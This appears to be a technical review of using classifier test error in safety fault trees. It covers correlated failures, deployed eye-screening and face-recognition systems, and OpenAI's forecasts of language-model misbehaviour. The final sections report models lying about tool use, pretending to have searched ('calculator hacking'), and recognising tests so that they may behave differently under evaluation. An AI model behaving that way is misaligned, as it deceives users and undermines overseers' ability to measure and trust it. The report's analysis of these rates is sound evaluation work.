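The vote did worse than two of the three individual classifiers. Nafreen and colleagues attribute this to the neural network's erratic performance and to errors it shared with the others. They also predicted the vote's accuracy from each classifier's accuracy and the correlation between each pair. The predictions were off by up to 0.11, though they improved with more training data.

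One possible reason is that they appear to have correlated the classifiers' answers instead of their errors. Two good classifiers give similar answers because both are usually right. If each errs independently on a tenth of the inputs and the two labels are equally common, the correlation between their answers is 0.64, although the correlation between their errors is zero. An analyst modelling an AND gate therefore needs the correlation between errors. These classifiers are also far simpler than a modern image network, so their figures shouldn't be used in a fault tree for such a network.

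### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues multiply six miss probabilities of 0.04 for the driverless freight train. At two demands a day, they get 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ unreported obstacles per hour, far below the target of 10⁻⁷.

All six channels could also miss the obstacle together because of one shared condition, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If this happens with probability c per demand, it adds 2/24 × c per hour to the failure rate, which exceeds the whole target once c is above 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. If it happened on one demand in 10,000, or once in about fourteen years, the rate would be 83 times the target.

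The result can miss the target even if there is no condition in which every channel is sure to fail. Let each channel miss 0.02 of obstacles on nine demands in ten and 0.22 on the tenth, perhaps because of rain or dusk. The average is still 0.04. If the channels are independent within each condition, all six miss with probability

0.9 × 0.02⁶ + 0.1 × 0.22⁶ = 0.000011,

nearly 2,800 times the published design's figure. The hourly rate is then 9 × 10⁻⁷, nine times the target.

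Gleirscher and colleagues regard bad weather as the one common cause that the design can't avoid. They expect the sensors to recognise it, because fog produces a series of identical images without shapes, while snow or a sandstorm looks like random noise. At least one channel should then report a fault, and the train stops. This is plausible for dense fog, but in thin fog or low sun the camera may deliver a normal-looking picture in which an obstacle is hard to see. If one demand in 100 occurred in weather that made all six channels miss the obstacle, the sensors would have to overlook that weather no more than once in about 8,000 such demands. To support that rate, testers would need some 25,000 bad-weather recordings without a failure.

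### Comparing explanations instead of errors

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for the remaining dependence. The testers would run both channels of a module on the same images and use an existing method to map the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. They would then check whether the two sets of maps are independent with a chi-squared test, which compares how often combinations of values occur with how often they would occur by chance. If the test showed a dependence, the developers would retrain the network or change its structure. If it showed none, Gleirscher and colleagues would conclude that the channels miss obstacles independently and multiply their miss probabilities. They report no results from such a test.

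That conclusion doesn't follow, because a map shows which parts of the image a channel relied on but doesn't determine whether the channel missed the obstacle. One channel may rely on the outline of the rails and the other on patches of colour, and both may miss a dark car at night. The test can also reject a good pair of channels. When a cow stands on the left rail, two working channels should both rely on pixels on the left, so their maps will be related because both have detected the cow.

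Finding no dependence in a test of this size is also weak evidence, because the dangerous kind is so rare. In 10,000 pictures, two independent channels would both miss about 16 obstacles. A condition that makes both miss one obstacle in 100,000 would add 0.1 to that count, which is too little to detect. If the same condition affected all six channels, its contribution alone would be eight times the target. Testing pairs is also not enough to justify multiplying six probabilities, since three or more events can be dependent even when every pair is independent.

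Comparing explanations may still hint, during development, that two channels have learned the same shortcut. For the fault tree, the list of obstacles that each channel missed is better data, and the testers already have it from the same runs.

### The detector and the signaller

A person can share a network's weaknesses too. At the crossing, the signaller overlooks one obstruction in ten on average. Suppose the rate is 0.02 by day and 0.18 at night, which averages 0.1 if half the obstructions occur at night. For the types of obstruction in the test, the tree should use

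0.5 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.17 × 0.18 = 0.0155,

whereas multiplying the averages gives 0.095 × 0.1 = 0.0095. In other words, given that the detector has missed an obstruction, the signaller overlooks it with probability 0.16, because most of the detector's misses happen in the dark.

If 2 per cent of the obstructions are farm animals and the network misses half of them by day and by night, the predicted frequency is

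12 × (0.98 × 0.0155 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.194 accidents a year,

or one every five years. Ignoring the dependence gave 0.124, and the analyst's first calculation gave 0.024. About 98 per cent of the predicted accidents now happen at night, so lighting the crossing would help both safeguards at once.

The signaller's error rate may also depend directly on the detector's output. A signaller who trusts the detector may only glance at the screen when it reports "clear", and would then miss more obstructions than in a test without the detector.

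Automatic safeguards can be just as dependent. Salvi and colleagues built a monitor that uses the weather, time of day and image quality to predict when the detector is unreliable. In their tests, the detector made a hazardous miss in about 0.005 of all images, and the monitor gave no warning for any of them. It also raised false alarms on 0.032 of the images, which brought its total error rate to about 0.037. Multiplying that rate by the detector's 0.005 would give a probability of 0.00018 for a hazardous miss without a warning, but the measured rate was 0.005, about 27 times higher. There were only about eleven hazardous misses, so the monitor might catch a few in a larger test. A monitor based on a neural network caught about 85 per cent of the hazardous misses, but it also raised false alarms on 77 per cent of the images.

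### Counting failures that coincide

The simplest alternative to multiplying error rates is to run both components on the same inputs and count the cases in which both fail. If two networks each miss 50 of 1,000 obstructions and have 20 misses in common, the analyst enters 0.02 for the pair, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.012 to 0.031. The test set has to represent conditions in the field, as it does for a single network.

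This measurement removes the independence assumption but saves no test effort. To support a joint failure probability below 0.0008, testers need 3,600 obstructions without a joint miss, the same number they would need to support that failure probability for a single detector. Multiplying two moderate error rates seems to avoid this work only because the analyst assumes the errors are independent instead of measuring how often they occur together.

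The signaller's failure probability takes less work to estimate, because the formula for an AND gate needs only the probability that the signaller fails given that the detector has failed. The railway could show signallers recordings of obstructions that the detector missed, mixed with views of a clear crossing. If they overlooked 8 of 50 obstructions, the estimate would be 0.16, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.29. The recordings should have the same mix of day and night as the field. Signallers who know they are being tested may watch more closely than usual.

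When two networks miss many of the same images, developers will want to retrain both on those images. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the corresponding trade-off for ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. The earlier count of joint misses therefore no longer applies after retraining, and the testers have to repeat it on fresh images.

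### Putting shared conditions into the tree

An analyst who knows the shared condition can give it separate branches. With six obstructions a year by day and six at night, the crossing's tree for the tested types becomes

6 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 6 × 0.17 × 0.18 = 0.0024 + 0.1836 = 0.186 accidents a year.

Within each branch the analyst still multiplies the failure probabilities, but now assumes only that the detector and the signaller fail independently of each other at night, and likewise by day. This assumption is weaker but still doubtful if, for instance, some obstructions at night are cyclists in dark clothes, whom both may be more likely to miss.

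Some shared causes should be basic events of their own. If the signaller's screen shows the picture from the detector's camera, a spider's web across the lens could hide an obstruction from both the signaller and the detector. With an invented probability of 0.001 per demand, the web adds 12 × 0.001 = 0.012 accidents a year. The web and the obstruction form a separate minimal cut set, so improving the network or training the signaller would not reduce this figure.

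For causes that nobody can list, reliability engineers use a beta factor, the share β of a component's failures that it has in common with its partner. If two components each fail with probability p, then

P(both fail) = β × p + [(1 − β) × p]².

With p = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this is 0.007, nearly three times the 0.0025 that multiplication gives. The 20 shared misses in the test above correspond to a β of about 0.38. A β based on experience with valves or pumps cannot replace such a test, because it reflects causes such as shared maintenance and is unrelated to which images two networks tend to miss.

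β also depends on the conditions in which a pair of networks is used. For the two networks with miss rates of 0.02 by day and 0.17 at night, the difference between day and night alone gives a β of about 0.07 when half the obstructions occur at night. At a crossing where all obstructions occur at night, that difference contributes nothing to β, although both networks miss far more of them. An analyst who applies a beta factor to a new site therefore has to check the mix of conditions there, as with the test error.

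Even a very small β can dominate the failure probability of a system with many channels. For the freight train, the probability that all six channels miss together is 0.04β. This is below 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ only if β is below 0.00003, meaning that at most about one miss in 33,000 is common to all six. If β were 0.01, 99 per cent of each channel's misses would be its own, but the train would still fail to report an obstacle about once in three and a half years of continuous running.

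## How has test error compared with failure rates in deployment?

Operators can count a network's failures in use and compare the rate with the one they expected from testing. Researchers have done this for networks that screen photographs of the eye for disease, and OpenAI has done it for its language models. Some networks failed less often in use than in the test, while one kind of failure was 21 times as common as the developers had forecast. In many published comparisons, though, the two figures measure different things, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the network.

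### What a fair comparison needs

Test error and the failure rate in deployment can be compared only if they count the same kind of failure. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial systems on photographs from a London screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that diabetes causes and that can lead to blindness. One system, Retmarker, missed 16.3 per cent of the cases that needed a hospital referral but only 2.3 per cent of those at the most advanced stage. Comparing one of these rates from a test with the other from deployment would show a sevenfold difference even if the network hadn't changed.

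Test error and the failure rate in deployment also need the same denominator. Suppose half of the 12 obstructions a year at the invented crossing occur at night and a few are farm animals. The detector then misses about a tenth of them, or 1.2 a year. If a maintenance log records misses per train, dividing by the 7,300 trains that pass each year gives about 0.00016. That is about 300 times lower than the test's miss rate of 0.05 per obstruction, even though the detector's miss rate per obstruction has doubled to about 0.1.

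Measuring a failure rate in deployment also requires knowing the right answer for each input. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, tested seven algorithms on photographs of 23,724 US veterans. No algorithm found more than 85.9 per cent of the cases of disease that the veterans' hospitals had recorded. Specialists then regraded 735 of the visits. According to the specialists' grades, the hospital graders had missed 17.8 per cent of the cases, and two of the algorithms found 92.7 per cent. The regraded set contained a larger share of severe cases, which are probably easier to spot, so better labels account for only part of the improvement.

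The last requirement is the hardest to meet in the field. Operators tend to check only the cases that the network flagged, so misses go unrecorded. Statisticians call this verification bias. Suppose a railway has 100 crossings like the invented one, with 1,200 obstructions a year in total, and the detectors miss 120 of them. Staff inspect every alarm and confirm the other 1,080. They also review the recordings behind a tenth of the "clear" answers and find 12 misses. Dividing 12 by the 1,092 obstructions they know about gives a miss rate of 0.011. But because they reviewed only a tenth of the "clear" answers, they should multiply the 12 misses by ten, which gives an estimate of 120/1,200 = 0.10. If they had reviewed no "clear" answers, the miss rate would have appeared to be zero.

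The London programme has a mild form of the same problem. A more senior grader rechecks every visit in which the first grader saw any retinopathy, but only a tenth of those in which the first grader saw none. Most disease that the first grader overlooks therefore stays on record as "no retinopathy", and if the software overlooks it too, its answer counts as correct. Nearly 132,000 visits ended with a grade of "no retinopathy", and perhaps 118,000 of those grades were never rechecked. If one in 1,000 of these unchecked grades was wrong and the best system, made by NEC, missed all of those cases, its miss rate would rise from 0.013 to 0.018. The correction would hardly matter for a system that misses one case in six.

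A comparison can meet all these requirements and still include too few events to be useful. If the network missed one of the 12 obstructions in the first year at the crossing, the field miss rate would be 0.083, or 1.7 times the test figure. Even if the test figure were exact, the 95 per cent interval for that ratio would run from about 0.04 to 8.

### One eye-screening system in three countries

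Google's system for diabetic retinopathy has been through several rounds of testing and use. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, list the earlier results beside their own. Doctors report sensitivity and specificity, which are one minus the miss rate and one minus the false alarm rate. Converted to error rates, some of the figures are:

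| Setting | Sample | Disease counted | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US test of 2016, first threshold | 9,963 images | Any that needs referral | 0.097 | 0.019 |
| Same images, second threshold | 9,963 images | Any that needs referral | 0.025 | 0.066 |
| Thailand, stored images, first screening | 5,738 | Sight-threatening | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Thailand, stored images, second screening | 4,148 | Sight-threatening | 0.099 | 0.021 |
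| Thailand, live use in nine clinics | 7,651 patients | Sight-threatening | 0.086 | 0.046 |
| India, routine use | 4,537 patients | Sight-threatening | 0.041 | 0.051 |

The first two rows of the table are for the same network and the same photographs at different thresholds. Changing the threshold cut the miss rate by a factor of nearly four, so a field figure can look much better or much worse than the 2016 test depending on which row an analyst compares it with. The 2016 test also counted milder disease than the later studies did.

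The Thai figures are the closest match. Researchers tested the system on stored photographs from two successive screenings of one group of patients. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) then used it live in clinics, as reported in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*. The miss rate in the clinics was 1.7 times the rate on the first stored screening and 0.9 times the rate on the second. The miss rates on the two stored screenings differed by a factor of two, so the variation between test sets was at least as large as any increase that live use may have caused. False alarms were a little over twice as common in the clinics as on either stored screening.

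The interval for the miss rate in the clinics, 5.0 to 12.9 per cent, is wide enough to include the miss rate from either screening of stored photographs. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues also had retina specialists look at the same patients' photographs as a safeguard, and the specialists missed 15.2 per cent of the cases. A railway deciding whether to replace a person with a detector would want to compare the detector's miss rate in use with the person's as much as with the detector's test error.

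The Indian study is closer to the field record a safety analyst would want. The system had screened about 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu. Brant and colleagues, some of whom work for Google or for Verily, its partner in the project, drew a random sample of photographs about once a quarter. Three ophthalmologists graded each photograph regardless of the system's result, which avoids verification bias. The miss rate was 0.041, lower than the rate in either of the stored Thai screenings.

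That figure is probably a little too good, because the researchers kept only the photographs on which all three specialist graders agreed. Photographs the graders disagreed on are likely to be hard for a network too.

Brant and colleagues also report that all 146 patients with severe disease in the sample were referred. The system graded four of them too mildly, but even the milder grade was enough for a referral. By the rule of three, no failures in 146 cases supports a failure probability below about 0.02. The researchers estimate that at least 22,200 patients with severe disease have been referred since 2019. At a failure probability of 0.02, the system would miss about 450 of every 22,200 such patients.

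### Opposite results for one product

Choosing among the figures for EyeArt, a retinopathy screening system made by the American company Eyenuk, makes it easy to get whatever ratio one wants between test error and failure rate in deployment. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, a review, reports the results of the trial that preceded EyeArt's approval in the United States. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* covers more than 100,000 consecutive patient visits, and Rudnicka and colleagues tested a later version in London.

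| EyeArt results | Miss rate | Ratio to the trial | False alarm rate | Ratio to the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial in several clinics | 0.04 | | 0.12 | |
| Version 2.0, consecutive visits | 0.087 | 2.2 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| Version 3.0.0, London | 0.018 | 0.45 | 0.398 | 3.3 |

An analyst who had only the second row would conclude that misses double in the field, and one who had only the third would conclude that they halve. In each row the two error rates move in opposite directions, as they do when somebody changes a threshold. The London study also counted a flag for mild retinopathy as a false alarm, because mild cases there don't need a referral. EyeArt's false-alarm rate falls from 39.8 to 26.4 per cent when only visits with no sign of retinopathy are counted. None of this shows that the network itself became better or worse.

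The other London results follow the same pattern. NEC's system missed 1.3 per cent of the cases that needed referral but flagged 69.5 per cent of the visits that didn't. The MONA system missed 15.8 per cent of the cases that needed referral and flagged 13.5 per cent of the visits that didn't. It missed 23.8 per cent of cases in patients aged 75 or over and 9.8 per cent in those under 30, so the same software would miss more cases in a programme with older patients than London's.

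Most of the cases the systems missed in London were early disease. Among 18,887 cases that needed referral in patients with good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 urgent ones. In a fault tree whose top event is "patient loses sight", those urgent cases would matter far more than the overall miss rate.

The veterans' study can't give a ratio, because the companies took part on the understanding that their algorithms would stay anonymous, and an anonymous algorithm's result can't be compared with its maker's own test. All seven algorithms had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use somewhere, yet their sensitivities on the full set of images ranged from 51 to 86 per cent. One missed about a quarter of the regraded cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most severe stage, while the hospital graders missed none of those they could grade.

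### Failures outside the network

Field records often include failures in which the network gave no wrong answer. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's system in eleven Thai clinics. According to MIT Technology Review's article on the work, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses often took the photographs in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of them as too poor to judge. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The system also had to upload each photograph, and one nurse reported that a slow connection had limited them to ten patients in two hours.

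The earlier Thai test, reported in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), couldn't have revealed these problems because all 25,326 images it covered were gradable.

Rejection is common elsewhere too. In India, Google's system rejected 20.9 per cent of the sampled photographs, whereas the ophthalmologists found 13.1 per cent ungradable. For patients over 60, it rejected nearly a third. At the veterans' hospitals, graders couldn't judge 16.2 per cent of visits in Seattle but only 2.5 per cent in Atlanta. The only difference in procedure Lee and colleagues report is that Atlanta's staff routinely used drops to widen the pupils. Using these drops would reduce the number of ungradable visits much more than training the network further.

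A study's treatment of such photographs can change the miss rate more than a move from test to field does. When Rudnicka and colleagues also counted visits that human graders had found ungradable as cases the software should flag, the miss rate of NEC's system rose from 0.013 to 0.041.

A fault tree should represent these failures as separate basic events. Suppose, in an invented example, that a system rejects a fifth of all photographs and refers those patients, that it misses 3 per cent of the diseased patients whose photographs it accepts, and that one referred patient in ten never attends the appointment. The network then misses 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024 of the patients with disease. The other 0.976 are referred, but a tenth of them don't attend, which adds 0.098. So about 12 per cent of the patients with disease never see a specialist.

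The network's miss rate is still 0.03, as it was in the test, but an analyst who compared that figure with the 12 per cent would think the network had become four times worse in the field. Halving the miss rate would reduce the total only from 0.122 to 0.111, and reminder letters might reduce it more. Similar events happen on the railway, such as somebody knocking a camera out of line or a signaller switching off the detector after too many false alarms.

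### Police face searches

Laboratory results for police face recognition can't be compared with the published counts of its use. The New Statesman (2026) reports that British police run more than 25,000 searches a month comparing an image, such as one from a security camera, with a national database of custody photographs. It also reports that live face recognition helped police make over 1,300 arrests in London between January 2024 and September 2025. Neither number is an error rate, and the arrest count leaves out both the people the system wrongly picked out and the suspects it failed to recognise.

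The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm behind the database searches. Its false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that still return a match. Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, gives this rate as 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Because the rate for Black people is more than a hundred times the rate for white people, the overall rate in use depends mostly on whom the police search for.

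The failure rate in deployment also depends on the settings users choose. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully pressed to keep using a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A laboratory figure for the more accurate version would not describe the system those forces were using.

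The same laboratory tested an Idemia algorithm that the Home Office intends to use in a new national service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports 100 per cent correct identifications and no false ones over a range of thresholds. As with any test without errors, an analyst would need the number of searches to calculate an upper bound on the error rate.

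Even a police force that wanted to measure its field error rate would struggle with verification bias. Officers who follow up a match may find out that it was wrong, but nothing prompts them to check for cases where the system failed to return a suspect whose photograph is in the database.

### OpenAI's forecasts for its language models

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI avoided most of these difficulties in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often a new language model would misbehave and then measured how often it did.

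The researchers take conversations that users had with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another language model then marks the replies that show any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers run the same check on a sample of the new model's real replies. If each reply counts as a demand, the share of bad replies found before release is an estimate of the failure probability per demand, and the earlier conversations stand in for the operational profile.

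The definition of failure and the denominator are therefore the same before and after deployment, and random sampling avoids verification bias. However, the labels are only as accurate as the model that assigns them. If it missed half of all bad replies both times, the ratio between the two rates would still be right, but both rates would be half their true values.

For GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, the researchers fixed the forecasts before they looked at the data from use, although they had improved the method after the release. Some of the results, per 100,000 replies, were:

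| Behaviour | Forecast | In use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content on self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Calculator hacking means that the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Over all 20 behaviours, the forecast was typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, which is a good result for most purposes in risk analysis.

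The largest errors, however, were underestimates, which are worse than overestimates in a safety analysis. Five forecasts were too low by more than a factor of two, while none was too high by more than a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues traced the causes by running GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. This removes any difference in what users asked, so any remaining gap must come from the test setup. For the behaviours with the largest errors, most of the gap remained. They estimate that with a perfect test setup, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect that the software that generated the test replies differed from the software that serves real users. The railway could make the same mistake by testing its network on sharp original photographs when the installed camera sends compressed ones, even if the test photographs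 had the right mix of day and night.

The accuracy of the forecasts still depended on the mix of inputs. Forecasts for three recent models were wrong by an average factor of 2.44 when they were based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when they were based on recent conversations from OpenAI's own users.

A much simpler forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one did in use, was about as accurate. On the published figures, it was also typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and at worst by a factor of about five. The simulation had the lower error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, but Williams and colleagues found no significant advantage overall. When a railway replaces one version of a detector with another, the old version's field record may therefore predict the new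 version's failure rate as well as the new version's test does, unless the new version behaves very differently.

### When the test is deliberately hard

Williams and colleagues also compared the failure rates in deployment with those on an ordinary safety test, made up of prompts that had previously caused models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave hateful replies to 5.7 per cent of the test prompts, about 150 times the rate of 0.039 per cent in deployment. The test rate was more than 1,200 times the deployment rate for violent content, and about 60 times for sexual content. For extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, the test failure rate was 0.0 per cent, but both kinds of reply occurred in deployment.

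Such a test is meant to find weaknesses, and its designers don't present its error rate as a forecast. But an analyst given only the headline figure couldn't tell whether to divide it by 60 or by 1,200 to estimate the failure rate in deployment. Importance-sampling weights could correct the figure only if someone knew how often each kind of prompt occurs in deployment.

The hard test's failure rate is also an unreliable guide to whether a new model fails less often in use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the test's failure rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent, while the rate in use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. Of the 13 changes of at least half from one model to the next, the hard test predicted the direction of 7 correctly, about as many as expected by chance, while the simulation predicted 12 correctly.

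Unlike a crossing detector, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of the material from ordinary tests as tests. It also classified about 5 per cent of real conversations and about 5 per cent of simulated ones as tests.

### Checking an entry in a fault tree

None of these studies checked a number that somebody had entered in a fault tree. Their results apply to single basic events, such as "network overlooks the disease", and the researchers didn't check whether a predicted accident frequency was right.

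Accident counts would be a poor way to check whether test error matches the failure rate in deployment. At the invented crossing, the analyst who used the test error predicted 0.024 accidents a year, while the fullest calculation gave 0.194. Even if the higher figure is correct, there is a 14 per cent chance of no accidents in ten years, and the railway would then have no reason to doubt the lower one.

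The probability of the basic event is much easier to check. Something blocks the crossing about 120 times in ten years. The detector would miss two or three of those obstructions if the entry of 0.02 were right, and about twelve if the miss rate were 0.103. Ten years of records would easily distinguish the two rates, as would one year of records from ten similar crossings. However, the railway has to record every obstruction, including those that the signaller caught and those that moved off before a train came.

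### Is there a general correction factor?

The results above don't support a fixed correction, such as doubling the test error before entering it in the fault tree. The eye-screening systems' miss rates ranged from about half to about twice the figure from an earlier test, mostly because of differences in thresholds, versions and definitions. OpenAI's forecasts came from a close imitation of real use, but would have had to be multiplied by 3.5 to be high enough for 19 of the 20 behaviours and by 21 to be high enough for all of them. Even the factor of 3.5 would have overstated the rate of self-harm content fivefold. The factor for the hard test would have been far below 1, except in the two categories where no factor would have worked.

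More studies wouldn't bring these numbers together, because the ratio of field to test error depends on the conditions at each site as well as on the network. The invented detector has a test miss rate of 0.05. Its miss rate would be 0.02 at a site where every obstruction occurs by day and 0.17 at a site where every obstruction occurs at night, so the ratio would be 0.4 at the first site and 3.4 at the second.

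Multiplying the test error by some factor is also the wrong way to correct for conditions that the test left out, such as farm animals, because these conditions add to the failure probability instead of multiplying it. If the test finds no errors, the corrected estimate is also zero, whatever the factor.

The published ratios also come from a favourable selection of systems. Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 manufacturers, of which eight took part, and Lee and colleagues invited 23 companies, of which five completed the study. Companies that expected a poor result had good reason to decline, and systems that did badly enough in early trials were never deployed. The typical ratio for an unselected network could well be worse, but it can't be estimated from these studies.

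A correction factor is easier to defend if it comes from local data. Suppose a railway has installed the same version of a detector at 20 crossings and measured the ratio of field to test miss rate at each. If the next crossing is exchangeable with those 20, in the sense used for conformal prediction, the chance that its ratio will exceed the largest so far is 1 in 21. The railway could therefore multiply the test miss rate by that largest ratio to get an upper bound on the field miss rate with about 95% confidence. Each of the 20 crossings would need enough recorded obstructions to measure its ratio, and the exchangeability assumption would fail if, for example, the next crossing were the first one with cattle.
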